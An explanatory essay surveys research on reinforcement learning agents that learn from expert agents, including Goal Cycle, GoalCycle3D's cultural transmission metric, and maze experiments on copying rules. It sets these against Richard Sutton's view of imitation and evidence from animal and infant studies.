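People preserve inventions by copying them, but the agents in hide-and-seek had no way to do this. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) put beginners in the same world as experts to test whether the beginners would learn from them. The experts pursued their own reward and had no reason to teach. A beginner could watch an expert only when one was in view and, unlike an agent that imitates labelled recordings of play, got no record of the expert's actions.

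### Why ordinary agents ignore experts

The world, Goal Cycle, is a 13 by 13 grid with obstacles and three identical goal tiles. An agent earns 1 point for the first tile it steps on and 1 for each further tile it visits in the right order. It loses 1.5 points for a wrong tile. Nothing in the world marks the order. Agents turn from red to blue as they earn reward and back to red after a mistake, so a beginner can see which agents are worth following.

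Suppose a beginner has stepped on one tile and tries another at random. It has an equal chance of gaining 1 point or losing 1.5, an average loss of 0.25, so it does better to stand still. In every run, agents that trained alone learned to step on one tile and stop, for a total of 1 point. Ordinary RL agents that trained beside experts did the same.

To see why, imagine an agent that earns reward only for reaching a goal behind a locked door. It watches an expert use a key to open the door, but doesn't reach the goal itself. Standard algorithms change the policy in proportion to

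Σ Rₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where Rₜ is the reward that follows step t, and the other factor is the change to the network that would make the action taken at that step more likely. Every R is 0, so the policy doesn't change, although the agent has just seen how to open the door.

Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the network a second job, which was to predict the agent's next view of the world. Training reduces

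loss = average of | sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁ |

where sₜ₊₁ is the next image and ŝₜ₊₁ is the prediction. A door that opens unexpectedly now produces an error, and so a correction, whether or not anyone earns a reward. To predict well, the network also has to anticipate where the expert will go, though nobody tells it which pixels are the expert.

With this prediction loss, most of the agents that trained beside experts outscored them, though the other runs failed completely. The successful agents waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed once it had found the order. Solitary agents with the same loss still failed, so the agents needed both the experts and the prediction. A loss for reconstructing the current view also worked, though less well. Reconstruction doesn't require anticipating anyone's movements, so part of the benefit probably came from learning to interpret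 the images.

Ndousse and colleagues say that their agents learned skills they could not discover alone. This is true of the solitary agents they tested, but the researchers could also produce skilled solitary agents with a curriculum that started with a low penalty and gradually raised it, so watching an expert was an alternative to that curriculum.

### New worlds with new experts

A habit of following whoever is doing well should be useful in other worlds too. Ndousse and colleagues tested this by placing the agents, with no further training, in three new worlds: Goal Cycle with four tiles, which has six possible orders instead of two; a larger grid divided into four rooms; and a maze. Each world contained experts at its task.

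The agents that had learned from experts did much better than solitary learners in all three worlds, but the solitary learners were easy to beat because they had never mastered the original game. More impressively, the agents also beat their own former experts in the four-tile game and the maze. In the four-tile game, those experts kept visiting tiles in the wrong order and lost heavily. Agents trained to imitate the experts' recorded actions did even worse than the experts.

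The habit also made agents dependent on experts. After about 500,000 games, one agent relied on them so heavily that its score without them fell. The researchers prevented this by switching to training in which it played three-quarters of its games alone. It then did better alone than agents that had never trained with anyone else.

### Remembering a route after the expert leaves

Following an expert is of limited use if the agent is lost as soon as the expert goes away. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained agents at Google DeepMind to remember what they had seen. Their world, GoalCycle3D, has bumpy ground, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. An agent earns 1 point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses 1 for a wrong one. The order works in either direction, so the chance of guessing it with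 n spheres is

2 / (n − 1)!

or 1 in 3 with four spheres and 1 in 12 with five.

The expert is a scripted bot that knows the order. During training it appears and disappears at random, which the researchers call *expert dropout*. The agent's network no longer changes during testing, so the agent has to keep the order in memory, much as AdA did with the rules of its world.

Bhoopchand and colleagues measure *cultural transmission* (CT) by comparing an agent's scores in three versions of the same task:

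CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo) / E

where E is the expert's score, and A_full, A_half and A_solo are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, for the first half only, and not at all. If the expert scores 20, some possible results are:

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails with or without the expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows but doesn't remember | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
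| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Finds the order by itself | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

CT measures how much an agent gains from the expert rather than how capable it is, so the best and worst agents in the table both have a CT of 0. An agent that follows imperfectly but remembers, scoring 15, 15 and 0, also gets a CT of 0.75, so the researchers had to test memory separately.

In a small, flat world with four spheres, training went through four phases. The agent first learned to move around, with little improvement in its score. It then learned to follow the bot, and CT rose to 0.75. Next it learned to continue after the bot had gone, and CT approached 1. Finally, CT fell towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to test possible orders for itself. It then did better than the bot, which wasted time going to the centre of each sphere when touching the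 edge was enough.

This last phase is the most interesting result in the paper, because an agent that trained without the bot avoided the spheres altogether and never learned to experiment. Copying the bot gave the other agent enough early success to learn from reward something the bot had never demonstrated. AdA learned to experiment without an expert, but its training program selected tasks at the edge of its ability. Bhoopchand and colleagues didn't test whether a solitary agent could learn GoalCycle3D with a similar curriculum, so an expert may again be only one of several ways to start learning.

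### Taking the ingredients away

Bhoopchand and colleagues removed the ingredients of their method to see which ones mattered:

| Missing ingredient | What happened |
|---|---|
| Expert | The agent avoided the spheres and scored 0 |
| Memory | The agent scored 0, even with the expert there |
| Attention loss | The agent treated the expert as background noise and scored 0 |
| Expert dropout | The agent learned to follow, but couldn't continue alone |
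| Gradual widening of the tasks | The agent did much worse in large worlds with obstacles |

The *attention loss* trains the network to predict where the other player is relative to the agent. The simulator supplies the true position during training, but the agent doesn't need it afterwards. This prediction is narrower than the one Ndousse and colleagues used, but it was just as necessary.

The last row refers to a program that adjusts seven features of the tasks, such as the size of the world and the speed of the bot. It widens the range of tasks when CT rises above 0.85 and narrows it when CT falls below 0.75. This keeps the tasks too hard for the agent to solve alone, so it keeps learning from the expert and never reaches the independent fourth phase. That is a sensible way to study copying, but someone who wanted a self-reliant agent would presumably let it reach that phase.

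### Tests with a human demonstrator

In the main tests, the agent played alongside a recording of a research team member who knew the right order. It reached a cultural transmission (CT) score of 0.85 in open worlds with four spheres, according to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the paper. It did less well with five spheres. In a separate memory test, it kept scoring well for several 900-step periods after the demonstrator left, although its training games lasted only 1,800 steps.

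An agent might also do better beside an expert for reasons unrelated to what the expert shows it. To rule this out, Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed a test from research on animals. Each order of spheres works equally well in either direction, but the expert demonstrates only one direction. In 1,000 trials, every full circuit that the agent completed correctly went in the direction it had been shown.

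The agent copied mistakes just as faithfully. When the bot demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept repeating it alone, losing points. It had trained only with near-perfect experts, so it had no need to learn when not to copy. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with experts of varying quality, including some with different goals.

These tests are good evidence that the agent can learn a route from a single demonstration. They are weaker evidence about learning from people, since there was only one demonstrator and a replay can't respond to the agent. The spheres also stayed in place when the expert left, so the agent may have memorised a path over the ground instead of an order of colours. The researchers point out that moving the spheres when the expert left would show which one it had learned.

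The method's success also depends on the environment. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) describes putting beginners beside experts that averaged about 16 achievements per game. The beginners gained nothing measurable from watching them, and their CT was indistinguishable from zero with or without a loss like the one Ndousse and colleagues used. One possible reason is that the agents may rarely have seen each other in a large open world.

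### What passes from expert to learner

An agent that watches an expert may learn only a sequence of moves, or it may learn more about the world than it would have alone. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) compared these possibilities in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, using simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares. Four squares in each maze gave rewards of 75, 50, 25 and 0. A learner had ten attempts alongside an expert and then ten alone.

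The researchers built in two simple ways of using the expert, neither of which involves working out what it wants. In *decision biasing*, the learner mixes its own policy with a tendency to move towards the expert:

π = (1 − ω) · π_own + ω · π_social

In *value shaping*, it adds a bonus, κ, to its estimate of how good an action is whenever it sees the expert take that action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + κ

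Suppose the learner would turn right at a junction 30% of the time, and the expert is off to the right. With ω, the weight on moving toward the expert, at 0.5, the learner turns right 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 65% of the time. When the expert leaves, this bias disappears and the learner keeps only what it found out on the way, whereas a bonus stays in the learner's estimates.

Keßler and colleagues tried both rules with and without a world model, which here is a record of where each move leads. The learner uses the model to practise with simulated moves between real ones.

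| Learner | Alone, same maze | Two rewards swapped | New starting squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision biasing, no model | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Decision biasing, with model | Kept improving and overtook the other three | Dropped, then recovered | Barely affected |
| Value shaping, no model | Stayed at a high level | Dropped | Dipped, then recovered |
| Value shaping, with model | Stayed at a high level | Dropped, then recovered | Dipped, then recovered |

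While the expert was present, all four learners did better than those that had nobody to watch. Once the expert was gone, the first learner did worse than even the weakest of those that had learned alone, because it had spent its time on the expert's routes and had poor estimates for everywhere else. The same narrow experience did little harm to a learner with a world model, which could use its record of the maze to plan again.

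Learners that had watched an expert ended up with world models closer to the expert's than solitary learners did, especially near the rewards. They never had access to the expert's model, but the expert led them to places where they could build a similar one themselves. This fits the results with curious robots, where the world model was also the most useful thing to keep when the task changed.

The changes were mild, however, since the new starting squares were one step from the old ones and the walls never moved. Keßler and colleagues also supplied the copying rules, whereas the agents in Goal Cycle and GoalCycle3D had to discover that copying was worthwhile.

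### Sutton's squirrels and the evidence from animals

Richard Sutton thinks that AI researchers make too much of imitation. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton says that there is "no basic animal learning process called imitation", only prediction and trial and error. Infants wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, and squirrels don't go to school. Patel objected that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top" of the basic processes. (In a later interview, Sutton described learning from others as extremely important.)

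Sutton's claim about basic processes has some support. The review *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* reports that newer analyses have strongly challenged the evidence that newborn babies imitate faces, which psychologists long believed. Imitation may instead develop through ordinary associative learning and rewarding contact with other people. Children are more likely to copy people with prestige, much as agents in Goal Cycle could follow the bluest expert. But *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* notes that the psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that this requires any mechanism beyond general ones such as attention.

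Learning from others seems to add more than a little. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bees a box of sugar water that opened only if a bee pushed a blue tab aside and then a red one. Three colonies had the boxes for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily putting a reward under the blue tab. Five of fifteen other bees then learned the whole sequence from a demonstrator, without a reward for the first step.

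The bees may have learned by following their demonstrators rather than by any sophisticated imitation. All five successful learners had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement, and a bee following closely behind would have made the same movement itself. Bridges and colleagues say that this explains the result without imitative copying. Even so, having a demonstrator got the bees past a step that they hadn't managed by trial and error.

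Chimpanzees can also learn from skilled peers. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024), researchers set up a machine that released peanuts if a chimpanzee pulled out a drawer, held it open, put a wooden ball in it and pushed the drawer back in. None of 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and fourteen others learned the skill within two months, each after watching at least nine successes.

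Some researchers argue that apes don't copy know-how at all, and that other apes merely draw their attention to places and objects, where they reinvent the behaviour themselves. The failures during the first three months count against this, but the estimated share of learning due to social transmission ranges from 18.5% to 100%, and van Leeuwen and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open. In another experiment, reported in *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make…*, human demonstrators failed to teach four chimpanzees to make stone tools, although that is a very small sample.

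Songbirds show how imitation and reward can work together. *Correctness is its own reward* describes how a young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and later practises alone until its own song matches. Researchers usually explain the practice as reinforcement learning, with an internal reward for getting closer to the song it memorised from the adult. Dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward, seems to be necessary. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports that young finches copy their tutor's song less well when researchers deplete dopamine in a brain region used for song learning.

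So Sutton may well be right that imitation isn't a basic process. But the argument about environments depends more on whether a learner can acquire skills in company that it wouldn't acquire alone, as the bees and chimpanzees apparently did. Contact with a skilled partner can also matter before any demonstration. Somogyi and Esseily (2014), in *Mimicry Enhances Observational Learning in 16-Month-Old Infants*, found that infants learned to fetch a toy with a rake best if the adult had first mimicked their play. Infants who had played alone beforehand didn't learn from the demonstration. The agents in GoalCycle3D had no such relationship with their bot, which behaved the same whatever they did.

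### When reward can teach copying

Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022) argue in *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?* that imitation itself "emerges from trial-and-error learning" in the right environments. Sutton could largely accept this position. In GoalCycle3D, for example, the agent earned points for entering spheres and none for resembling the expert, and it learned to copy because copying brought more points.

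*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* explains what makes an environment suitable for learning from experts. If an agent can see everything that affects its reward and learns a separate value for every possible situation, the expert's behaviour adds no information beyond what the agent could learn from the situation itself, so reward can't train it to pay attention to the expert. Copying helps when the expert's behaviour reveals something hidden, such as the order of the spheres, but it must also yield more reward than finding out alone. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong tiles, their agents didn't learn to rely on experts.

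Bhoopchand and colleagues cite *Reward is enough* and say that an agent can learn cultural transmission "purely from individual reward". This is too strong for either project, since both needed an extra loss that taught the agents to predict something about the world or the other player. But it correctly describes what the agents were trying to achieve. The reward for visiting goals was the same with and without an expert, and adding the expert let agents succeed where they had failed. This strongly supports the missing-experience objection, and is more a reason to put skilled partners into the environment than to give up reward.

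This approach needs partners that are already skilled. In GoalCycle3D, the bot was skilled because programmers gave it the right order. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest replacing the bots with earlier generations of learning agents. Each generation could then copy the last and improve on it, as their agent did when it learned to outscore its bot.
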